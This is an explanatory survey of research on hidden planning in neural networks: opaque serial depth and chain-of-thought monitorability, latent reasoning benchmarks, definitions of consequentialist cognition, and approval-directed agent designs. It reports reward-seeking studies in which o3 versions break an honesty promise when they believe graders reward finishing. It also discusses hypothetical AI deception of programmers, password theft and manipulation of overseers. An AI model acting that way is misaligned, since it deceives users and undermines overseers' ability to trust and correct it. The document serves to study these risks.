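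*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, between two points that people can read, such as one written token and the next. Each operation has at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers therefore has a depth of three, since a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. The depth is at most 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and at most 11,662 for the 27B version, so the upper bound is only 2.6 times as high for a model with 27 times as many parameters.

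Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different definition and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, and S is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling S adds only 60 to the depth and doubling d adds 240, while doubling L doubles it.

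Most of these operations just add up numbers, so a depth of 5,160 is nothing like a plan of 5,160 moves. A bound on depth also limits planning only if the problem can't be solved in fewer, wider steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give planning in Markov decision processes, where actions can have random results, as an example of a problem that probably can't be solved that way. Under a widely believed but unproven conjecture, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve all such problems. But some kinds of look-ahead, such as finding a route through a known map, can be done in fewer, wider steps.

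### Joining short paths into long ones

Suppose a road runs through nine towns, A to I, and each town has a note naming the next one. Following the notes from A to I takes eight lookups. Now suppose that in each round, every town simultaneously replaces its note with a copy of the note held by the town it points to. After one round each note names the town two steps ahead, after two rounds four steps ahead, and after three rounds A's note names I, eight steps ahead.

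Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, used this kind of doubling to design transformers by hand. The prompt lists the one-way links between the points of a graph, and the network has to reach a target, writing one point at a time. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the network can look this many steps ahead before each move:

horizon = 1 + 2^(k − 3)

The first layer copies the start of each link next to its end, storing both in one place. The second layer records which points are one step away. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance, and the last layer checks which available moves bring the target within range.

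A six-layer network has three doublings, so the recorded distance grows from 1 to 2, 4 and then 8. The move the network is about to make adds one more step, for a horizon of 9. A ten-layer network has seven doublings and a horizon of 128 + 1 = 129. Ma and Sojoudi also provide computer-checked proofs of their theoretical results.

The network determines only whether the target is within range. It takes the first suitable move on its list, even if another would reach the target sooner. When the target is out of range, it falls back on depth-first search, which follows one branch to a dead end and then backtracks. The design also lets every token attend to every other token, whereas tokens in most language models can't attend to later ones.

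The figure of 129 steps doesn't carry over to chess. The construction needs the whole map in the prompt and room in its activations for every point on the map. A chess network receives only one position and would have to generate the vast number of others itself. The opponent also chooses every second move, so a player can't necessarily force a good position just because it is reachable.

### What training finds

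Training will not always find a network that someone can build. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training works, but only for their two-layer network, which writes out an ordinary depth-first search and has no extra look-ahead. Even for this network, they fix the first layer and part of the second in advance and choose the training examples carefully.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) provides older evidence that a network can learn path-joining from training alone. It analyzes a small six-layer transformer that had learned to find paths in trees. The network starts at the goal and climbs towards the root, about one link per layer. For longer paths, it also assembles pieces at other tokens in parallel and joins them in the last layers. The task was easier than general search because every point in a tree has only one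 parent, so a network that works backward never has to choose between routes.

Also in 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that next-token training failed completely on a very simple graph with branches. It looks like a star, with several paths of equal length leading out from the centre:

S → A → B → C

S → D → E → F

The network has to get from S to F. Nothing near S shows whether A or D leads to F, so the network must either follow both branches or work back from F. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write the whole path. During training, a network is given the correct path so far, so once it is past the first point after the start, it can get each new point by following a single link. It learns to do this but never learns to choose that first point, which is the only part that requires looking ahead.

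Saparov and colleagues had more success in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025), where they trained small transformers on a mixture of easy and hard problems. The networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. Each layer expanded the set of points that the network had identified as reachable, much as in Ma and Sojoudi's design. But the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't solve this.

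In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) explain the conflict between these results by distinguishing the ability to carry out a strategy from the ability to discover it. They returned to star graphs but asked each network only for the first point on the right branch. They trained each network on a single path length, so it couldn't learn an easy case first and extend it, and they gave it no credit for getting partway.

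| Model | Training on the task | Longest path solved above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6M parameters | From scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | None, only examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

These numbers come from a lenient test, since a model passes if it does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. The models fail on a graph of 13 points with two branches of six steps but solve larger graphs with shorter branches, so the size of the graph isn't what limits them.

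Ma and Sojoudi's formula implies that an eight-layer network could be built to look 33 steps ahead. Their design differs from the one Xu and colleagues trained, so the comparison is loose, but the gap between 33 steps and 3 is very large. Making the small transformer deeper didn't help it discover longer strategies, which is a reason not to read too much into the earlier chess test of networks with different numbers of layers.

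The larger models never did better than guessing when trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps, but after training on five-step paths they could solve some paths of up to eight steps. This is probably because a partly learned strategy gets no partial credit. A network quickly learns to output some neighbour of S, which scores the same as guessing, and after that its score doesn't improve until the whole strategy works, so training has nothing to build on.

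This is harsher than most real training. Ordinary text contains problems of every length, so it is closer to the mixture that Saparov and colleagues used. But GPT-5.4 was trained on ordinary text and still reached only seven steps. OpenAI has since released more capable models, which the study didn't test.

Writing out the steps removed the limit on look-ahead in these tests. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backwards from the target, the models learned to solve 20-step paths, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

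### Learning to plan from a slower procedure

If look-ahead is so hard to learn from final answers, a network may need a better training signal. Leela's policy network got one from tree search. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi et al., 2026) gives a general account of this kind of learning. It defines internalization as a change in a system's weights that lets the system do in a few steps what it used to do in many, and it gives AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the results of its own search, as an example. The formal definition requires the fast version to give the same answer as the slow one on every input, which no chess network does.

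They tested the idea on counters. For example, a counter modulo 5 that starts at 2 and receives the inputs 3, 4 and 1 moves to 0, then 4, then back to 0. They trained transformers to write every intermediate state, then removed the written states one at a time until the transformers had to give the final state immediately.

Networks with only four layers learned to do this for sequences of 15 to 25 steps. They have too few layers to compute one step per layer, and they don't need to. The final state depends only on the total, here 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 10, which leaves no remainder when divided by 5, and a network can add the numbers in parallel. With the same number of parameters, wide networks internalized the procedure more reliably than deep ones, which is further evidence that written steps don't simply turn into layers.

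As the networks took shortcuts and dropped more of the written steps, they became less accurate on sequences with unusual totals. A chess network that learned from search could have the same weakness. It may match the search's results on familiar positions by using a method that takes less computation, then fail on positions where that method doesn't apply.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that training with written steps, then gradually removing them, can teach a network to determine whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. This is computationally hard to learn from inputs and answers alone, because a guess that includes most of the right bits is no better than a random one. With written running totals, a simplified one-layer transformer learns which bits matter, and then keeps answering correctly as the totals are removed. Xu and colleagues had a similar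 result with star graphs. After they gradually removed the written steps, their small transformer solved two-branch graphs with paths of six steps, twice its earlier limit.

This explains how a network can learn look-ahead from examples that contain the steps, even when that look-ahead would be very hard to discover from scratch. Language models see many such examples because they are trained on huge amounts of written reasoning. This doesn't prove, however, that training will produce a search.

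*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a model of its environment, however it was trained, in the sense that someone could recover one from its choices. Suppose an action works 70% of the time, and the agent will try it 100 times after choosing one of two goals, either more than k successes or at most k. A competent agent prefers the first goal when k is small and the second when k is large, and it switches near k = 70, so its choices reveal the probability. Repeating the test for every action and situation gives a full model, which becomes more accurate as the agent gets more reliable and can handle longer goals.

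The proof needs strong assumptions. The agent must see the complete state of an environment that has finitely many states and fixed rules, and it must be able to get from any state to any other. It must also accept any goal of the required kind and do nearly as well as the best possible agent. Leela and the Sokoban agent each have one goal, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover agents that only have to achieve immediate results.

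The theorem is about what an observer could work out from an agent's choices. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy it without looking ahead. The result makes it likely that a capable general agent knows the consequences of its actions, but it doesn't show that the agent predicts them each time it acts.

### What frontier models can do without writing

Researchers can measure a language model's hidden reasoning by making it answer immediately. One common test requires the model to combine facts, each of which counts as one hop. For example, to answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

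*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate step, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. Small models still have trouble. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on two-hop questions with three possible answers. Only the 8B transformers did clearly better than guessing, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

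Larger models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a set of questions on real facts that are hard to guess or memorise:

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but some of the remaining answers may have involved hidden reasoning.

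Part of the difficulty of multi-hop questions is recalling the facts. When the prompt supplied tables of all the facts needed and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and over 75% of the four-hop questions. The depth needed for a hop therefore varies, and a hop isn't comparable with a step in a star graph or a move in chess.

Filler also helped Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro reach their scores. Before answering, the models read the numbers from 1 to 300, which are unrelated to the question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Filler lets a standard transformer do more computation in parallel, but it can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because every filler token passes through the same layers.

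Filler also helps with mathematics. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 easy competition problems and required it to answer immediately. It solved 45% of them, which rose to 51% when it was given either filler or several copies of the problem. With five copies, it solved about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three or four minutes. One such problem is to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). Opus 4.5 estimated the solving times itself, and some problems may resemble ones from its training, so the comparison with people is rough.

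Hidden reasoning has improved a lot since GPT-4, and added depth probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Models have mostly become better at using a similar number of steps, and the star-graph results suggest that they still leave many steps unused. The shallow planning measured so far is better evidence about current training methods than about what these architectures can do.

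### Designs with longer hidden chains

Other designs would raise the bound itself. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, so two loops of 60 layers are as deep as 120 ordinary layers. A latent-reasoning model feeds its activations back into the first layer in place of written words. If the 60-layer model described above took 100 such steps, its depth would rise from 5,160 to 516,000. Among open-weight models that reason in writing, Sheffield and colleagues find none with a depth above 17,000.

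Text diffusion models are harder to classify because they produce a block of text by revising it repeatedly, and their depth depends on whether people can read the intermediate drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's diffusion model with Gemma 4 26B, a similar model that writes one token at a time. If the drafts are readable, DiffusionGemma is only 1.1 times as deep as Gemma 4 26B. If they aren't, its depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of revisions, which is usually 12 to 16 but can reach 48.

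OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already be a step in this direction. Its written reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, and some reports suggest it has a looped design. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 applies to Astra too, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that the company's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. It is still unclear why Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor.

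Depth is also an imperfect measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because of long chains of operations that each take very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. By design, the measure also counts a model's written reasoning as readable even if training has garbled it.

### Long lines on paper, shallow choices

A model that writes out its reasoning can follow a chain of any length, but it may not act on what it finds. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row, a game where two players place pieces anywhere on a 4 by 9 board. They held a tournament between 27 language models and used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 reasoning traces, from the 14 models with complete traces, into trees of the moves each model had considered.

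Models that considered more moves won more often. The number of first moves they compared mattered, but search depth made no measurable difference once that number was taken into account. On average, the deepest line in a trace was 1 to 3.5 moves long, depending on the model. Earlier estimates for human players were 4 to 6 moves, but these were inferred from the players' choices because a person's search tree can't be read directly.

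To find out how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues compared two formulas for predicting the chosen move. One carries scores back from the ends of the lines, as a chess engine does. The other, a myopic formula, scores only the position right after each first move. In the earlier example of the capture and the quiet move, the first formula predicts the quiet move and the myopic one predicts the capture. The myopic formula made better predictions for every model tested. When the two disagreed, it was right 1,236 times and the other was right 512 times.

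The researchers then edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns, so the written reasoning does affect the choice. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

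This is good evidence that the models could choose a move without the deeper text, but weaker evidence that the text never influenced them. A model might work through a long line of play, conclude that a move is strong, and then state this in a paragraph about the move itself, which would remain after the long line was deleted. The myopic formula also takes some account of the future, because it counts the opponent's unfinished rows, and three in a row indicates a threat on the next move.

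The star-graph models used their long written chains, since they couldn't have solved twenty-step paths without them. Xu and colleagues had trained them on exactly which steps to write, and the answer depended on every step. In four-in-a-row, however, a model can often find a decent move from the threats on the board, and then a long analysis makes little difference to whether it wins.

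## Whether learned look-ahead is consequentialist cognition

The language models that played four-in-a-row predicted outcomes several moves ahead, but those predictions had little influence on which move they chose. Whether a network counts as consequentialist depends on that influence, and also on which of several definitions one uses, since they classify the same network differently.

### Four places to draw the line

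Arbital's entry on consequentialist cognition gives AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's account, in which a system reasons this way if it takes an action because it predicts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. Yudkowsky defines the category this way because arguments about what an AI would do usually assume this ability. One such argument is that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would try to make itself smarter. This works only if the AI can predict that a smarter version of itself would make more paperclips.

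According to the entry, the reasoner only has to be a consequentialist about the actions and outcomes in question, so a system could be a consequentialist about chess moves and nothing else.

The definition is also very broad. Arbital's examples include going to the airport in order to be in Oxford the next day, and throwing a ball in the direction that the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, predicts will knock over a can. People don't consciously list possible throws and compare them, so the definition doesn't seem to require a search through alternatives.

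*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that "score high according to some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in a bottle only as a result of its designer's search for a shape that would. The paper defines optimizers by their internal process because good behaviour in training doesn't reveal what a system is aiming at. A learned optimizer with the wrong objective might behave perfectly until its objective and its developers' require different actions, and then competently pursue its own.

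Abram Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that this covers only one of two things people mean by optimization. In selection, a system can examine many options and keep the best, as a chess engine does. In control, it gets one attempt in one world and steers towards a target as events unfold, as a thermostat does. Demski gives examples instead of precise definitions. One of his controllers is a rocket that has a model of the world and a represented target, but whose steering rule gives the right correction directly. He drew the distinction because Hubinger and colleagues had explicitly excluded control, which he doesn't think is obviously right. A *mesa-controller*, a trained network that steers towards some target of its own, could do harm without any search. A safety method that prevented search by limiting a network's computation would not affect such a controller.

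*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) distinguishes direct optimization, which finds the best action for the present case, from amortized optimization, which learns a general mapping from situations to good actions. In reinforcement learning, planners that assess particular futures are direct optimizers, and model-free methods are amortized ones. Millidge draws the distinction because the two should improve and fail differently. A direct optimizer does better with more computing time on the present decision, while an amortized optimizer's performance depends on what its training covered.

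A commentary on the essay, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, quotes the definition from Hubinger and colleagues and says that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The main difference is that a programmer can write a direct optimizer by hand, while a mesa-optimizer must arise in training. This similarity shows a problem with classifying systems by how they learned. The Sokoban agent would count as amortized because it learned by a model-free method, yet internally it selects among alternative routes anew in every level.

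### The definitions applied to four systems

The table splits these definitions into parts and shows whether each part applies to DeepMind's chess transformer, Leela's policy network, FAR AI's Sokoban agent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku when it writes a couplet. "Unknown" means that nobody has run an experiment that would settle the question.

| | Chess transformer | Leela's policy network | Sokoban agent | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
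|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes represented | Chance of winning; future positions unknown | Its own later moves | Box pushes up to fifty steps ahead | The planned last word |
| Alternatives compared | By code outside the network; inside, unknown | Two lines compete, perhaps only in the last step | Yes, rival routes | Holds two words at once; comparison unknown |
| Outcomes scored | Each move gets a winning chance; scoring of later positions unknown | Unknown | Partly: targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it | Unknown |
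| Goal changeable at run time | Only in the outside code | No input for it | Targets can move; the kind of goal is fixed | The prompt can set a new task |
| Scope of the goal | One game | One game | One level | One line of verse; any wider goal unknown |

The Sokoban agent comes closest to Yudkowsky's definition. It represents where the boxes will go and favours routes that end at a target, so it has a forecast and something like a preference. The preference is crude, since the agent will take a longer route if it finishes planning that route first. But if throwing a ball at a can meets the definition, the agent's planning seems to meet it too.

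Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a learned optimizer. It meets the search half of that definition. The other half requires an explicitly represented objective, and nobody has found a number in the network that rates a whole route. Arguably, the objective is spread across the weights that strengthen paths touching a target. Whether that is "explicit" enough is partly a matter of wording, but if the objective were stored in one place, someone could swap it and watch the agent plan for something else. Moving a target on the board changes where the agent pushes boxes, but getting it to push boxes *away* from targets would presumably take new training.

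For Leela and Claude, the forecast is better established than the preference. Claude can write towards "rabbit" without having rated that ending against "habit".

The chess transformer is part of a program that picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. This takes a forecast and a preference, so the complete program satisfies Yudkowsky's definition even if the network only recognises patterns. The program is arguably an optimizer too, but not a *learned* one, because a programmer wrote the search. The preference is easy to find because it is in the code. Changing "highest" to "lowest" would make the program play the move the network rates worst, with no change to the network itself.

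Demski's notion of control fits all three game-playing systems. A chess network steers towards a win whatever the opponent plays, and the Sokoban agent reroutes when a wall appears in its path. All three would be controllers even if they didn't look ahead, so we can't use this criterion to identify what look-ahead adds. A network without look-ahead could therefore still steer towards the wrong thing.

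### Is a planned checkmate a small version of a dangerous plan?

One could argue that planning a checkmate, though harmless, is the same process as planning to deceive a programmer. In both, the system works back from an outcome to the action that would bring it about. On this view, the chess network is harmless because of its subject matter. Nothing in its input or output corresponds to being switched off, so it can't plan to prevent that. A planner that also understood its developers could apply the same process to them. Since Yudkowsky's definition is relative to a subject, a narrow consequentialist becomes a wide one by learning about more actions and outcomes, without any new kind of thinking.

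This argument is much stronger for language models than for networks that play board games. The Sokoban agent's machinery extends paths of box pushes across a grid and has no obvious application to other subjects, whereas Claude plans rhymes using concepts that it also uses in other tasks. Language models also already have a concept of shutdown, so very little would have to be added for them to plan about such things.

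Others think a skill can stay confined to its task. Claude planned "rabbit" because the prompt called for a rhyme, and there is no sign that it pursues rhymes in general or would try to get more requests for poems. A coding model might predict that stealing a password would help it finish and still not steal it, because its training never made such predictions affect its actions. On this view, training produces many separate habits, each with its own local aim, and a general pursuit of outcomes appears only if something in training produces it. Leela's forgotten puzzles lend this some support, because they show that a network can represent where an action leads without choosing on that basis.

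Another argument against calling learned look-ahead consequentialist cognition is that trained networks break down on unfamiliar cases, as the chess network of Mészáros and colleagues did on strange boards. A network that has only learned good answers to familiar cases should fail in this way, whereas a true optimizer with an accurate model of the situation should keep working.

This doesn't separate the two kinds of system very well, though. The Sokoban agent failed on large boards even though it had a planner, and Stockfish, a real optimizer, misjudged a fortress.

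A breakdown in ability is also less worrying than skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Such an agent can still be good at getting through a level while heading for the wrong thing. Limits on what a network can do outside its training are therefore little reassurance if its skills carry over but its intended goal doesn't.

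### Whether training joins narrow skills under a wider goal

The disagreement would matter less if narrow aims always stayed narrow. A commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* gives a reason to expect otherwise: reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them, which is consequentialist reasoning. One reply is that this depends on the reward, since developers could also score how a model reached its result and give credit for a good outcome only when the reasoning behind it was principled.

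Reward itself is one goal that could span many tasks. Whether a model is writing code or solving equations, a grader (the automated process that scores its output) determines what training strengthens, so working out what the grader rewards is useful in nearly every task. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model that considers faking its test results, but refrains because a grader would probably detect it, is seeking reward without hacking it. A simple game-playing agent can also hack its reward with no concept of reward, for example by driving a boat in circles to collect points.

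Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that aims for a good grade and a model that aims to do the task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders prefer one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. They kept both preferences out of the prompt, where a capable model might have recognised a test. If the copies then wrote code in different styles, the difference showed whether they were following the graders' preferences or the leadership's.

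The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. When the team set users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law against one another, with no grader involved, the differences changed comparatively little. So the models weren't just becoming more obedient to whatever authority the documents described.

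In another test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the larger change was that it became honest once it believed honesty would be rewarded.

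This resembles the missing test for goal scoring, since the options stay the same and only the belief about which one is rewarded changes. But it tests behaviour, and a model could pass by following a simple rule, "do what graders like", without predicting any consequences. Some of the models reasoned about graders in writing in 30% to 32% of transcripts, on evaluations designed to bring this out, but written reasoning provides little evidence about look-ahead within a forward pass.

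There is also some evidence from model internals. Anthropic found internal representations of being graded, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is quoted in a reader's comment on the web summary of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Steering against these representations reduced some of the behaviours that graders reward. The effects were mostly superficial, such as habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies.

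A goal of pleasing graders is much broader than a planned rhyme, since it applies to both coding style and honesty. Its time horizon is less clear. Approval might be the final goal, or a means to something later, such as avoiding changes to the model's weights. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between these, and only the second would clearly be a plan that extends beyond the task.

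The finding also may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Theory gives some idea of when a trait like this should spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In the simplest case, where training makes each answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, the equation reduces to this:

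change in the trait's frequency ∝ p × (1 − p) × d

Here p is the share of answers that show the trait, and d is how much more reward those answers earn on average. If d is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.018 when 10% of answers show the trait and 0.05 when half do. If no answer shows it, the right-hand side is zero, and training has nothing to strengthen. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward. In the paper's simulations, reward depended only on an action's quality, and a trait that was only correlated with quality changed as the equation predicted.

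Variety in training should matter as well. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 practice attempts. With ten kinds of task, the model gets 10,000 attempts to develop tricks specific to each kind. With a thousand kinds, it gets only 100 for each, but a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 100,000. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even when it starts out very rare. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in its starting frequency can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly fixed factor.

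Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team verified it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. If OpenAI's training was more varied, this could explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differ, but nobody has tested that explanation.

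The same pressure would favour any habit that helps in every task, including checking one's work, so it doesn't specifically favour a dangerous goal. It is also mostly absent from the training of Leela and the Sokoban agent, because each learned only one game.

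## What it means for AI designs meant to avoid consequentialist cognition

Training can produce look-ahead inside a network, so leaving out an explicit search program doesn't ensure that an AI system won't plan. Most designs meant to avoid consequentialist cognition also rule out something else, such as goals defined by outcomes, training over long horizons, or action in the world. Whether internal look-ahead defeats a design depends on which of these restrictions its safety relies on.

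| Design | What the designer rules out | Effect of internal look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Network used without search | A program that tries out future moves | Brings back some of what the designer left out |
| Approval-directed agent | An outcome for the agent to pursue | Compatible with the design if it serves the overseer's judgement, but it could serve something else |
| Myopic training | Reward for what happens after the current step | Allowed, since the rule limits rewards and not thoughts |
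| Predictor or imitator | Choosing outputs for their effects | Allowed while it models someone else's plans |
| Scientist AI | Acting on the world to reach goals | Allowed within a prediction, unless the system picks predictions for their effects |

### Choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano's later post *Abstract approval-direction* has the agent maximise how good the human operator would, on reflection, consider its action.

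This rule doesn't mention outcomes, which matter only because Hugh thinks about them when he rates an action, so the foresight is meant to come from him. How he rates actions also determines how much risk Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the action that is actually best 1 and the rest 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for needless caution. If Hugh rates driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000 and needless caution 0.9, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, so Arthur stays put.

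An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions. Christiano hopes to raise this limit by having Arthur predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had hours to think, powerful computers and many assistants, which takes up none of Hugh's actual time. Hugh could also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line a chess program should explore next rather than which move it should play.

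The rule also changes what Arthur gains by influencing Hugh. Christiano has illustrated this with an action, X, that makes Hugh more generous with all his ratings, and an alternative, Y, that he always rates slightly higher. With a starting rating added for X, the numbers look like this:

| | Rating of X | Rating of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hugh after X has made him generous | 0.7 | 0.8 |

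An agent that maximises the ratings it actually receives will choose X, because X earns 0.7 and Y earns 0.6. Arthur instead compares the ratings that the same Hugh would give both actions, and Y scores higher in either row.

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, describes the idea as judging plans by the overseer's current standards. A plan to brainwash the overseer would score badly, even if the overseer would approve of it once brainwashed. (IDA is a family of training methods that Christiano proposed for building such agents, and which Byrnes doesn't expect to work.) Byrnes discusses two difficulties that Abram Demski raised. No person could inspect the billions or trillions of plans an agent might consider, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the overseer, and the substitute's judgments may differ from the real person's. The substitute also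 knows only what the person knows, so it can't judge a plan that relies on science the person has never heard of.

Byrnes thinks human pride shows that a mind can work this way. People who take pride in being honest usually don't want to trick someone they admire into thinking they're honest, even if they could get away with it. The example makes the design more plausible, but Byrnes has no worked-out plan for building it into an AI.

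### Goals inside the agent

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and he might pursue goals to do so, such as running a calculation because he expects it to improve his predictions. Christiano raises this problem and answers that Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed too. Arthur would then run the calculation because Hugh would rate that step highly. Not every step can be chosen this way, since a program must move data around before it can work out what anyone would approve of, but Christiano points out that goal-directed programs also depend on steps that they don't choose for a reason.

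*Approval directed agents* ends with three open questions: whether these agents can be as useful as goal-directed ones without an extremely powerful overseer, whether examples are enough to define approval, and whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. Christiano thinks the last question is probably the most important.

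Learned look-ahead makes that question harder to ignore. A programmer who builds a system from separate parts can decide how each part chooses its next step, but nobody approves the steps inside a trained network. In Leela, an attention head carries information from a later move to the present one because doing so improved performance during training. *Approval directed agents* warns that searching for an agent by judging candidates only on their behaviour would give designers little control over how the agent works inside, and probably couldn't produce an approval-directed agent. Christiano later withdrew that conclusion and wrote that such methods, including gradient descent, could probably produce one.

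Yudkowsky's objection, as Christiano summarises it, goes further. People solve hard problems with something vaguely consequentialist, for example when they decide which ideas deserve attention, so predicting an intelligent agent probably requires consequentialist reasoning too. A design that "just" needs a good predictor of people therefore moves the consequentialism into the predictor. Leaving consequentialism out of the explicit design makes matters worse, because training will produce it anyway in a form that nobody understands. The objection applies directly to Arthur, who must predict what Hugh would conclude after hours of thought.

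Christiano thinks most of this argument is right but disagrees about what follows from it. He thinks an agent that defers to people can start with mistaken assumptions and accept corrections, while an agent with a fixed goal needs the right assumptions from the start. He also thinks researchers should first try to solve the problem for existing learning methods, even if future AI uses different ones.

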